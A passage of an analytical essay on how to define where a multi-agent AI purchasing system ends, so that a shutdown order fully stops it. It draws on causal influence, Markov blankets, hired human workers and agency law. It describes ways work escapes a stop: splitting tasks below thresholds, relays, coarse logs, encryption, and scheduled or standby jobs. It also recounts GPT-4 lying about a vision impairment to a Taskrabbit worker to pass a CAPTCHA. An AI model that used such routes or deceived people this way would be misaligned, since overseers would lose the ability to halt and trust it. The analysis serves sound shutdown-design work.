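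Garrabrant and colleagues also define the reverse operation, internalizing, which would bring the tape program back into the agent. The mathematics is consistent with counting the program as inside or outside the agent, so the manager can't use it to choose between them. It does establish that "the orchestrator doesn't control it" and "the orchestrator's work has ended" are separate claims.

### Getting under a threshold

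Influence comes in degrees, so a practical version of the criterion would probably need a threshold. Suppose the ordering system will place 100 orders, and a test shows that 60 of them would change if helper B decided differently. B's influence is 60%. If the company requires any part with at least 30% influence to halt, B counts as part of the system and must halt.

A developer then replaces B with three helpers that each handle 20 of those orders. Each has an influence of 20%, so all three count as outside the system. The manager presses the button, the company reports that the system has stopped, and 60 orders still go out. The developer may have made the change only to get the work done faster.

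Work can still escape a lower threshold if it is divided among more parts. Work with a total influence of I escapes a threshold of θ if someone divides it evenly among more than I/θ parts. At 30%, four helpers with 25 orders each could handle the whole afternoon's purchasing. At 10%, it would take eleven. The lower threshold also covers parts that mostly do something else. If marketing's translation agent wrote letters that swayed 12 of the 100 orders, it would now have to halt, and marketing would lose a day's work.

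One reply is to measure joint influence. Changing the decisions of all three helpers at once changes 60 orders, so the group counts as inside the system. But it is hard to know which groups to test, because ten parts form 1,023 groups, twenty form more than a million, and each test means simulating the afternoon again. The rule must also ignore groups that would pass without one of their members, or any part would count as inside when tested with helper B. Even with this restriction, a minor part with 10% influence counts as inside when paired with one of the 20% helpers, because together they reach 30%.

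Researchers who study which steps of an agent's work mattered face a similar problem. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that delete or replace one event in a recorded run, run the rest again, and compare the results:

ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ[eᵢ → ∅])

Here τ is the recorded run, U measures how well it turned out, and τ[eᵢ → ∅] is the run with event eᵢ removed. Removing one event at a time misses backups. If two helpers would each place the same order when the other failed to, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. A standby copy of the orchestrator would score zero for the same reason.

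One of the surveyed methods, CAR, handles such overlaps with Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when the parts join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. The two backup helpers would get 50% each, so both would be inside the system. But the three helpers that split B's work would still get 20% each, because their contributions simply add up. Shapley values divide their joint influence among them, which puts each one back under the threshold.

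Splitting the work among helpers gains nothing if the company applies the test to each order instead of each part, because the number of helpers that handled an order doesn't change whether it traces back to the ordering system's decisions. Helper C and the translation agent could also keep doing the rest of their work. The company would need to record the decisions that led to every order and have a program that can refuse one order while letting the next one through.

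### Influence over a longer period

To cover the tape program, the company could stop measuring control at a single moment. It could instead count a part as inside the system if a different decision by the orchestrator at any time since the work began would have changed what the part does after the stop. The tape program would then be inside because of the orchestrator's decision at 13:50, and making helpers ignore messages would no longer put them outside.

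Finding out what a different decision would have done requires rerunning events from that point. C3, another method in the survey, keeps the conversation fixed up to a chosen decision, has one agent send alternative messages, and compares how the task ends. This works for software in a test environment, but the manager can't rerun the morning with the real supplier, and a simulated one may behave differently. A language model may also answer differently on each run, so a single rerun would be weak evidence.

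Looking back at past causes also makes the system much larger. Suppose the carton supplier hired two temporary workers because of the ordering system's purchases. Their work now depends on what the orchestrator decided last month, but managers would not expect a stop order to send them home. Or suppose the orchestrator set up a weekly stock report in the spring, and the finance department has since rewritten it and taken it over. The ordering system created the report, but shutting down the system does not require stopping the report.

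Launch control could lapse when someone else who has the right to take over the work does so. That handles the stock report and the temporary workers, who answer to the supplier. But it makes authority part of the test again, and again allows the earlier trick of collecting approvals in advance. If maintenance formally adopted the tape program at 13:55, the program would once more be outside the system.

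### Who chooses the variables

Every test so far assumes that someone has already listed the variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on such prior choices. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

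They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand may be best seen as part of the person or as an object in the surroundings, depending on how the person uses it. They mention two ways to make a boundary precise, a cut in a graph and a Markov blanket, which separates inside from outside statistically. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

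Kenton and colleagues also conclude that which variables their procedure labels as the decision and the goal depends on what the graph includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer and a workshop builds it. When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph omits only the blueprint, and the goal if it omits only the readings.

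*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism. *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes something a mechanism variable, and the same causal structure can be written with or without them. For a problem with the structure of the mouse example, the procedure identifies an agent only if mechanism variables are included. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, commented on zac_kenton's announcement of *Discovering Agents* that its main value lies in clarifying concepts, and that practical algorithms hardly matter to it. A company that wanted to use the procedure as a shutdown tool would need more from it than conceptual clarity.

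In the ordering system, an analyst who left the scheduler out of the causal graph would see purchases stop at 14:00 and resume at 02:00, apparently because of a new agent's decisions. Including the scheduler shows that the old system made the later purchases too. A developer who wanted the system to look small could leave out such variables, and no experiment on the remaining ones would reveal the omission.

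If the manager says what the stop is for, though, that purpose limits the choice of frame. Abel and colleagues mention one possible principle for choosing, which is to pick the frame that best explains or predicts, but they leave the question open. The purpose of a stop order is a more direct guide, because the graph has to contain every route by which the company could still buy something. Zhu and Wang's protocol requires the same of its list of services.

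Reinforcement learning has a precedent for working around a boundary that nobody can settle. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers may count a data-preparation step as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The choice changes the value functions, which measure expected reward, and can change the guarantees for the same algorithm on the same problem. Jiang proposes analyzing the algorithm in a way that gives the same result wherever the boundary is drawn. The nearest equivalent for the manager is to look at the orders themselves, because whether a roll of tape was ordered at 15:00 doesn't depend on whether the tape program counts as part of the ordering system.

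## Markov blankets as the test of where the system ends

Abel and colleagues mention two ways to make a boundary precise. One of them, the Markov blanket, needs no threshold for influence. A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. A shutdown rule based on it would require the blanket and everything inside it to halt, but nothing beyond it.

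Programs exchange messages through channels that create Markov blankets almost everywhere, including between an orchestrator and a helper that follows its instructions exactly. This rule may therefore suit software less well than it seems to, even though engineers can list and record the channels.

### Conditional independence

Two variables are independent if learning one doesn't help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if learning one doesn't help predict the other once the third is known. For example, umbrella sales help predict whether the streets are wet, but not for someone who already knows whether it rained.

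Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, write η for the external states, μ for the internal states and b for the blanket. The blanket condition is

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

or, equivalently, p(η | b, μ) = p(η | b). The second version means that an observer who knows the blanket gains nothing about the outside from looking inside.

They give a small example with one normally distributed variable of each kind. The table shows the inverse of the covariance matrix.

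| | External | Blanket | Internal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blanket | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Internal | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For jointly Gaussian variables, the blanket condition holds exactly when the precision matrix entry linking the external and internal variables is zero, as it is here. Inverting the matrix shows that these two variables still have a correlation of 1/3, which disappears only when the blanket variable is known. So the inside and outside of a system can still be correlated across a Markov blanket, as long as the blanket accounts for everything they have in common.

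### An instruction, a store and an action

Suppose the orchestrator chooses between two pallet suppliers by flipping a fair coin, X. It writes the result to a shared store, M, and a helper reads the store and orders from the chosen supplier, which is action Y. If both steps copy perfectly, X = M = Y, so X fully determines Y.

The standard measure of how much two variables reveal about each other is mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. X and Y have one bit each, and the pair also has only one, because the two always match:

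I(X; Y) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

Now suppose an observer reads the store and finds a 0. Both the instruction and the action must be 0, so neither has any uncertainty left for the other to remove:

I(X; Y | M) = 0

The store therefore separates the orchestrator from the helper. If the orchestrator is inside the system, the store is its Markov blanket and the helper is outside, even though the helper played no part in choosing the supplier.

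If copying is perfect, the instruction, the store and the helper always have the same value, so any one of them is a blanket between the other two. If each copy instead goes wrong 10% of the time, only the store separates the other two.

| Pair | Perfect copies: shared | Perfect copies: shared, given the third | 10% errors: shared | 10% errors: shared, given the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
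| X and Y | 1 bit | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| X and M | 1 bit | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| M and Y | 1 bit | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Well-built software copies messages almost perfectly, so it is close to the first case, where the statistics alone can't show which variable lies in the middle. An experimenter could find out by overwriting the store and seeing whether the order changes, as in the causal tests above.

The same reasoning applies to any system whose parts communicate only through queues or shared memory. Helper A takes its work from a queue, so the queue separates it from the orchestrator. Helper B is separated from helper A in the same way, and so is the warehouse clerk who reads requests on a screen. A manager who halted only the orchestrator and its blanket would leave both helpers and the clerk working.

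The definition also does not favor the orchestrator's side of the store. Conditional independence is symmetric, so the store is also the helper's blanket, with the orchestrator outside. Someone could also put all three variables inside and use the channel to the supplier as the blanket. Each choice satisfies the condition, so someone has to decide what is inside before looking for a blanket.

A blanket does help with a different problem, deciding where to intercept messages. If every instruction to the helper has to pass through the store, locking the store prevents new instructions from arriving. Khan's gate relies on the same idea. But locking the store doesn't affect instructions the helper has already read.

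### Pearl's blankets and Friston's

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with graphs of variables. In these graphs an arrow runs from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly. The blanket of a variable x consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents:

mb(x) = pa(x) ∪ ch(x) ∪ copa(x)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Markov blankets with a burglar alarm. Movement by a burglar or a cat sets off the alarm, and sometimes a power surge does too. A neighbor, John, phones when he hears the alarm or when his tinnitus makes him think he does. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and the tinnitus, so anyone who knows the state of both can estimate the chance of a call without knowing whether there was a burglar.

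The movement's Markov blanket contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it could also have caused the alarm, so once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely.

Pearl's Markov blanket lists the variables that matter for estimating another variable, which reduces the work of estimating it. In the burglar alarm example, the alarm is the Markov blanket of John's phone call, but it is not the call's physical edge.

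In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), the neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the premise that for a thing to exist, its internal states must be statistically separable from the external states around it. The Markov blanket separates them. It consists of sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. For a cell, the blanket would be roughly the membrane and the structures that move it. For the orchestrator, the sensory states might be incoming messages and stock readings, and the active states its outgoing tool calls.

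If Friston's reading is right, a shutdown rule could be based on it. The ordering system would have a boundary whether or not anyone had drawn one, and an engineer could find it.

### Whether a blanket in a model is an edge in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's use of Markov blankets does not follow from Pearl's. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is part of a model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary in the system being modeled. Inferring the second from the first requires extra assumptions, which the success of the mathematics doesn't supply.

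In a simulation that Friston published in 2013, particles in a virtual soup clump together. Friston recorded which particles affected which, selected the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their parents, children and co-parents to get the blanket. The blanket particles formed a ring around the eight, much like a cell membrane. But Friston had chosen the number eight, and he recorded only the electrochemical forces between the particles, not the Newtonian ones. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would also have given a different result.

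Co-parents, the other causes of an internal state's effects, are another problem for this test because they also belong to the blanket. In a knee-jerk reflex, neurons in the spine can fire because a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon or because the patient's brain sends a command. If the brain's command is the internal state, the hammer is another cause of the same effect, so it lies in the patient's blanket, and Friston's rules would make it part of the patient's sensory surface. Similarly, in the ordering system, the carton count in the stock database depends on helper A's changes and on entries from the returns desk, so those entries are part of helper A's blanket. A rule that halted the blanket as well as the internal states would stop people from returning cartons.

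Ramstead (2021) replies in *The empire strikes back* that there is only one kind of blanket, which researchers use in two mathematical settings. Ramstead compares it to the number 1, which is the same number among the integers and the reals, although only the reals include numbers between 1 and 2. Ramstead takes an instrumentalist position, on which scientific models are useful fictions and a blanket is part of a scientist's model of a boundary. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that using the theory does not by itself confuse the map with the territory, though a researcher could still make that mistake.

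Bruineberg and colleagues answered that Friston's blankets have requirements that Pearl's lack, chiefly a particular pattern of which states may influence which. They also pointed out that Friston, in his own reply, describes the two as the same thing and then confirms that the theory uses blankets to make claims about what exists. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose a continuum between the instrumental and literal readings, an idea Bruineberg and colleagues were sympathetic to. Others wanted stronger criticism. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets would not achieve what their proponents expect even if everyone accepted them.

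Ramstead's defense concedes most of what matters for a stop order. If a blanket is a feature of a model, two engineers with different models of the ordering system can each find a correct blanket in a different place, and the mathematics gives the manager no reason to prefer one. The literal reading would give a reason, but it needs an argument that a particular model captures the system's real structure, and an engineer who had that argument would already know where the system ends. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) reaches a similar view from the difference between observing and intervening, and concludes that the blanket depends on the observer.

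### Variables, scales and moments

Even researchers who use Friston's framework have to choose where to draw the boundary. According to *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), modelers usually draw it around an agent's brain and leave the body outside, as Sutton and Barto's convention leaves out an animal's muscles. An engineer could likewise draw it around the orchestrator's language model, leaving its notes and tools outside, or around the whole program that runs the model.

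Friston's blankets can also be nested. In his 2019 monograph, he moves from a solar system to a planet, a city, a commuter's brain and a single neuron, each with its own blanket, and accepts that no scale is privileged except the one that matters for the thing in question. In the ordering system, a single helper has a blanket, and so do the orchestrator together with its helpers, the purchasing department and the company. All four pass the test, so a manager can't use it to decide which one is "the system".

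In a commentary printed with Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl point out that the present state of a blanket often fails to separate inside from outside. In their example, a friend hands someone a phone number on a piece of paper, and the person memorizes it and puts the paper in a box. The memory and the paper now share the number, but nothing the person can currently see or do contains it.

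This happens constantly with queues. Suppose helper B reads an instruction at 13:50 and the queue deletes it. At 14:00 the queue is empty, whatever the instruction was. Knowing that it is empty reveals nothing, so the orchestrator's decision and the helper's coming order still share one bit:

I(X; Y | queue at 14:00) = 1 bit
I(X; Y | everything that passed through the queue) = 0

Virgo and colleagues propose conditioning on the whole history of sensing and acting, which separates the two sides under mild assumptions. An engineer using a blanket as the test would therefore need a complete log of the queue, because a snapshot taken at the moment of the stop could make the orchestrator and helper look joined when conditioning on the log would separate them.

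Friston's version of the condition also fits shutdowns poorly because it describes a system in a steady state, whose overall statistics do not change over time. A system that has just received a stop order is leaving its steady state.

### Detecting blankets that move

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) define Markov blankets over paths, meaning whole courses of events, and allow the parts that make up a blanket to change over time. Their main motivating example is a flame traveling along a fuse. The flame burns different fuel at every moment, so no fixed set of particles is the flame.

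Work in the ordering system behaves a little like this. The pallet order is inside helper B at 13:58, on the queue server at 14:00, and might be in the supplier's software at 14:05. A boundary tied to particular programs would no longer contain the order once it moved outside them, just as lineage misses the 02:00 job.

Beck and Ramstead also accept that blankets are too common to identify things by themselves. Every element of a system has one at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of parts. They therefore add a principle from outside the theory, parsimony, and look for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. The method works as follows:

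1. Take many small measurements over time, such as the temperature at each point on the fuse.
2. Assume that a few hidden variables summarize the environment, the boundary and the object, and that the environment and the object affect each other only through the boundary.
3. Label every measured point, at every moment, as environment, boundary or object. A point can change its label, but it can't go from object to environment without being boundary in between.
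4. Alternate between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables until both settle, adjusting the model's equations along the way.
5. Repeat the fit at least ten times and keep the best-scoring run. The score rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes complexity.

The new method was tested on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball knocks out the ball at the other end of a row. An older method that assumed a fixed blanket always found one object centered on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new method usually found one of two divisions. In the more common one, the moving balls were the object, the resting balls were the environment, and a boundary appeared only briefly, during collisions. In the other, the resting balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

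On the burning fuse, the best-scoring runs labeled the reaction zone as the object and its front and back as the boundary. Some lower-scoring runs labeled the burned part behind the flame as the object instead. In the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos, a point circles one center and then switches to another. The method labeled the point "object" near one center and "environment" near the other. The last test was a simulated cell that assembled itself from loose particles. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the method found five: the initial disorder, a simple and then a complex membrane, and a loose and then a tight nucleus.

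The results show that the method can follow an object whose parts keep changing, at least in small simulations. They also suggest two problems for shutdown. The method had two reasonable answers for Newton's cradle, but a manager shutting down a system needs a single answer. The cell's membrane counted as two objects because its behavior changed as it grew, so an ordering system that restarted overnight with a different set of helpers might also count as a new object.

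Their tests did not include software agents. Possati's extension, described below, is about product design, and its main example is a cup. Applying the method to the ordering system would mean turning logs of text messages, tool calls and database changes into numerical measurements, and the version that Beck and Ramstead tested also assumes fairly simple linear equations for the hidden variables. Those obstacles might be solvable, but it is less clear why the simplest description of a company's data should put the line where the manager wants it. If purchases and deliveries follow each other closely, that description might well treat the ordering system and the carton supplier as a single object.

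Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, makes nearly the same complaint about product design, where the most statistically natural surface may not be the one that makes a cup work. Possati adds requirements to the method and penalizes any division that violates them. The penalty for requirement k is

v = w × max(0, |φ − τ| − ε)

where φ is the value that the fitted model predicts, τ the target, ε the tolerance and w the weight. When the data fit several divisions equally well, the requirements decide between them, and when the data carry no information at all, the requirements decide alone.

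A manager could require, for example, that no purchases be made after the stop. That would probably improve the result, but the system's boundary would then come from the requirement rather than from the Markov blanket.

Beck and Ramstead's definition of an object type may be more useful. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave the same way over time, whatever is inside. A standby orchestrator that exchanges the same kinds of messages as the old one would count as the same type, even though no launch record connects them. This could help someone notice that stopped work has resumed under another name. But it would also flag an identical purchasing system at another warehouse that nobody had ordered to stop, so someone would also need to check whose work each system was doing.

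### Meeting the condition while the work continues

A developer who wants a helper to count as outside the system only has to put something between it and the orchestrator. If an instruction passes through three relays to reach the helper, each relay separates the two, so the developer can call any of them the system's edge and would probably pick the first. Most companies wouldn't need to change anything, since queues, logs and databases already sit between their agents for engineering reasons.

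If the manager used the outermost blanket instead of the nearest, there would be no natural place to stop, because the channel to the supplier is also a blanket, and so is the supplier's channel to its own suppliers.

A coarse record of the helper's actions can hide its connection to the orchestrator. In the pallet example, if the log records that the helper placed an order but leaves out the supplier, the entry is the same whichever way the coin falls, so it shares no information with the orchestrator's instruction. The helper would look independent even if the orchestrator controlled it directly, with no store between them. A coarse record of the store can instead make the helper seem to belong with the orchestrator. If the log holds only the number of messages in the store, which is always one, the instruction and the action still share a full bit given the log, so the store no longer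 counts as a blanket.

A statistical test gives the wrong result when influences cancel out, even if the records are accurate. Suppose the orchestrator flips a coin each afternoon to divide 300 cartons between its two helpers.

| Coin | Helper A orders | Helper B orders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The coin determines both helpers' orders but shares no information with the total. Someone who tested only the company's total purchases would conclude that the orchestrator did not influence them. An experimenter who held helper B at 200 would see the total vary between 300 and 400 depending on the coin. This pattern does not require any intent to deceive. Any system that holds spending to a fixed budget produces it, and the more closely the system keeps to the budget, the less its decisions show in the total.

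Encryption has a similar effect. Suppose the orchestrator and helper share a secret key that is, like the instruction, a fair coin flip, and the store holds 0 if the instruction matches the key and 1 if it doesn't. The stored message then shares no information with either the instruction or the helper's action, while the instruction and the action still share one bit, whether or not the observer has read the store. An analyst who doesn't know about the key would drop the store as irrelevant, although deleting the message would prevent the order. If the analyst includes the key, the store and key together separate the two sides again. Since much of the traffic between services is encrypted, an outside analyst would often face this case.

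### Critch's directed boundaries

In a 2022 series of essays on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed using Markov blankets to formally describe the boundaries of people, groups and institutions, so that researchers could state what it means for an AI system to respect or violate those boundaries. The series defines a boundary as a directed Markov blanket, in which time and the direction of influence matter.

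Critch divides the world into four parts: the viscera V, which are a system's insides; an active boundary A, through which it acts; a passive boundary P, through which the world acts on it; and the environment E. Two quantities measure leaks at each step in time:

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)
exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Infiltration is the information in the environment about the system's next state that is not already in the system's own state or its passive boundary. Exfiltration is the information that leaves the system without passing through its active boundary. If both are zero, information enters only through the passive boundary and leaves only through the active one. Both can be small without being zero, so the definition also suits real boundaries, which leak a little.

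The orchestrator would score very well. Its context and notes are the viscera, incoming messages are the passive boundary, outgoing tool calls are the active boundary, and almost nothing gets in or out any other way. But the helpers belong to the environment, as they did with the simple store. A low leak score shows that a part is well sealed, which is useful for protecting it, but it doesn't show how far the part's work has spread, which the manager needs to know.

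Respecting a system's boundary can conflict with an order to stop it. If the manager types "stop" into the chat, the message arrives through the passive boundary and the orchestrator's model decides how to respond. If the manager kills the process, the environment changes the viscera directly, which counts as infiltration unless the designers listed the kill signal as part of the passive boundary. If they forgot to list it and allowed no infiltration, the system could be stopped only by a request that its model chose to follow.

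## People who act on the system's requests

At 14:00 the warehouse clerk has a request from the ordering system to clear a loading bay, and the courier is on the way to collect samples from a supplier. The manager can kill the programs but can only ask these two people to stop, and both will probably carry on after every program has exited. A cleared bay and a box of samples would be further effects of the stopped work, so the system isn't quiescent until somebody deals with the two requests. This doesn't settle whether the clerk and the courier are themselves parts of the system.

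### How AI systems hire people

The best-known early case comes from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested the model for dangerous abilities. In one test, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. It messaged a worker on Taskrabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, who asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the browser on the model's instructions, so the model did not hire the worker unaided.

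By 2026, agents could hire people directly on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* dates its launch to February 1, 2026. Agents can connect to it through MCP, the standard that also connects them to software tools. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, a customer describes the task and the proof required, and the customer's agent may choose the worker. The marketplace holds the payment in escrow until the customer approves the proof. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people signed up in the first weeks.

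Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job postings publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software. A person may have been behind some of the 99, but one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total, since one posting can hire many people.

Work on some of the jobs could have continued after the agent that posted them was shut down. One agent asked for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. If the user had shut the agent down that afternoon, a stranger might still have turned up with the drink. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar note that the developer may not have known about them. If so, the developer could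 have closed the editor without realizing that people were still working.

Other agents hire people for longer, as in a San Francisco store opened by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run small businesses. An agent named Luna hired two full-time workers there. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Luna also handles inventory, pricing and suppliers, while the staff greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

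### Reasons to count people as parts

If the courier collects the samples at 15:00, the ordering system's plan moves forward an hour after the stop. A delivery robot sent by the system would have the same effect, and the manager would want it halted. Perez includes human users in the description of agentic AI, alongside models, sensors, credentials and cloud infrastructure. A criterion that ignored people would also encourage developers to use them in place of software. For example, a developer could replace helper A with a freelancer who places the same packaging orders, and the system would seem to stop sooner.

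A hired person may also know very little about the work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a chain in which a user instructs an agent and the agent instructs a person, who may not know the purpose. Krook is concerned with crime, where courts apply the innocent agent principle and treat someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime as an instrument of whoever arranged it. The courier knows an address, a pickup time and a fee. In that respect, the courier is more like a tool call that is still running than a colleague who shares the system's aims.

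In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers made a stronger case for including outside things, though their subject was the human mind. They compare two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. Their reasons are that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. They accept that another person, such as a secretary or an accountant, could play the same role.

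The clerk might qualify if, every morning for a year, the orchestrator has asked the clerk which loading bays are free, received an answer and not checked it. The clerk would then be working as the ordering system's memory of the bays. The courier, whom the system has hired once, would not qualify.

Adams and Aizawa replied, first in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), that something does not become part of a thing just by being coupled to it. In later work they gave the example of the heart, which affects how the kidneys filter blood by pumping it to them but does no filtering itself. By the same reasoning, the clerk's answers can affect what the orchestrator buys without making the clerk part of the orchestrator. Clark answered that the notebook doesn't have to think by itself, only to be part of a larger system that does.

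A formal model doesn't settle whether the clerk is part of the ordering system either. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) models a user and a computer as two agents, each with its own Markov blanket and each in the other's environment. That puts the clerk outside the ordering system, but only because the model assumes two agents from the start.

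The manager doesn't need to settle whether the clerk is part of the system. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the clerk stops being part of the system's memory once the system no longer consults them, just as Otto's notebook would stop being part of his if he gave it up. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the clerk was never part of the system. Either way, nobody has to halt the clerk, but somebody has to withdraw the request or the clerk will still clear the bay.

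### Stopping a person and ending a request

People can refuse the system's requests. The clerk might ignore a request because the bay is full of another department's goods, or ask a supervisor first. A helper agent may also refuse an instruction, but the manager can kill the helper. The company can tell its own clerk to stop, but it can only cancel the courier's job. If the boundary included people, the manager could not make the system stop, because those people would be free to refuse.

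People also have their own reasons for acting. The clerk may want the bay clear for a fire inspection, in which case the request made no difference. The two workers at Andon Market are employed by Andon Labs and could go on selling goods if the company switched Luna off. It would be odd to count Luna as still running because they were still working.

Krook describes a case in which Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail also had his own intention, which shutting down the chatbot would not necessarily have ended.

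The boundary can include the request and leave out the person, because the arguments for inclusion mostly concern the work and only the arguments against it concern the person. A request belongs inside the boundary from the moment the system sends it until the person finishes the task, declines it or learns that the request no longer stands. If the clerk learns that the request has been withdrawn and clears the bay anyway, the clerk is acting on their own decision or someone else's instruction.

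By this rule, a cancellation must reach everyone working on the request. If the clerk's phone is in a locker when the cancellation is sent, the request is still open, just as a tool call is still pending after the manager has asked the server to cancel it. If the clerk has asked two temporary workers to help, the cancellation has to reach them too.

The rule also covers requests to restart the system. Suppose that at 13:50 the orchestrator sent an engineer a request to restart it if it stopped responding. If the engineer does so at 14:10 without having heard about the stop, they are completing an old request. If they know about the stop, restarting the orchestrator is a new decision, and the company can ask whether they had the authority to make it.

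### Why the people who rely on an agent must hear that its authority has ended

Lawyers have long dealt with people who keep acting on withdrawn permission. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Courts and legislatures in the United States often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of authority.

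An agent has actual authority to act as long as the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action. An agent has apparent authority as long as an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and that belief traces back to something the principal communicated.

Section 3.06 lists the ways actual authority can end, including the agent's death, an agreement and revocation by the principal. Under section 3.10, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Section 3.11 states that ending actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority held by an agent". Apparent authority ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

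The Ninth Circuit's *Roberts v. Pacific Spine Specialists* (2017) shows the effect of section 3.11. Warren Roberts, a surgeon, authorized his lawyer to offer a settlement in which neither side would pay anything. Three days later, he emailed the lawyer asking him not to dismiss the case until they had talked. The other side accepted the offer without knowing about the email. The court held that the settlement was binding because, even if the email had ended the lawyer's actual authority, it could not have affected his apparent authority. The decision is unpublished, so other courts need not follow it. If the ordering system had sent its offer to the courier at 13:58 and the courier had accepted at 14:03 without hearing of the stop, the company would be in much the same position as Roberts.

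A company therefore has to tell people when it ends an agent's authority. According to an older contracts treatise, Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, it must directly notify everyone who has dealt with the agent, while a published notice is enough for others who might be misled. The exception is an agent authorized to do only one act, whose authority ends without notice once the act is done. The ordering system has dealt with many suppliers over a long period, so the exception would not cover it.

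Under these rules, the clerk, who works for the company, probably has authority to clear the bay until the clerk has notice that the company no longer wants it cleared. The courier, an outsider, relied on the ordering system's apparent authority, which lasts until the courier has reason to doubt it. The manager's decision at 14:00 therefore changes little for either of them until they hear of it.

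### Where the analogy with AI fails

The law of agency assumes that the agent is a person. Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even if it serves as an intermediary. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives as one reason that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to be under the principal's control. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that it is unclear who the principal is, because model trainers, hosts, developers and users all steer an AI agent, and that the company providing the AI service is the more plausible agent. If the ordering system came from a vendor, the manager might have to revoke the vendor's authority.

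A human agent who learns that their authority has been revoked has reasons to stop, such as liability and reputation, but Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The orchestrator might read a message withdrawing its authority and carry on, so the manager must also cut off its access.

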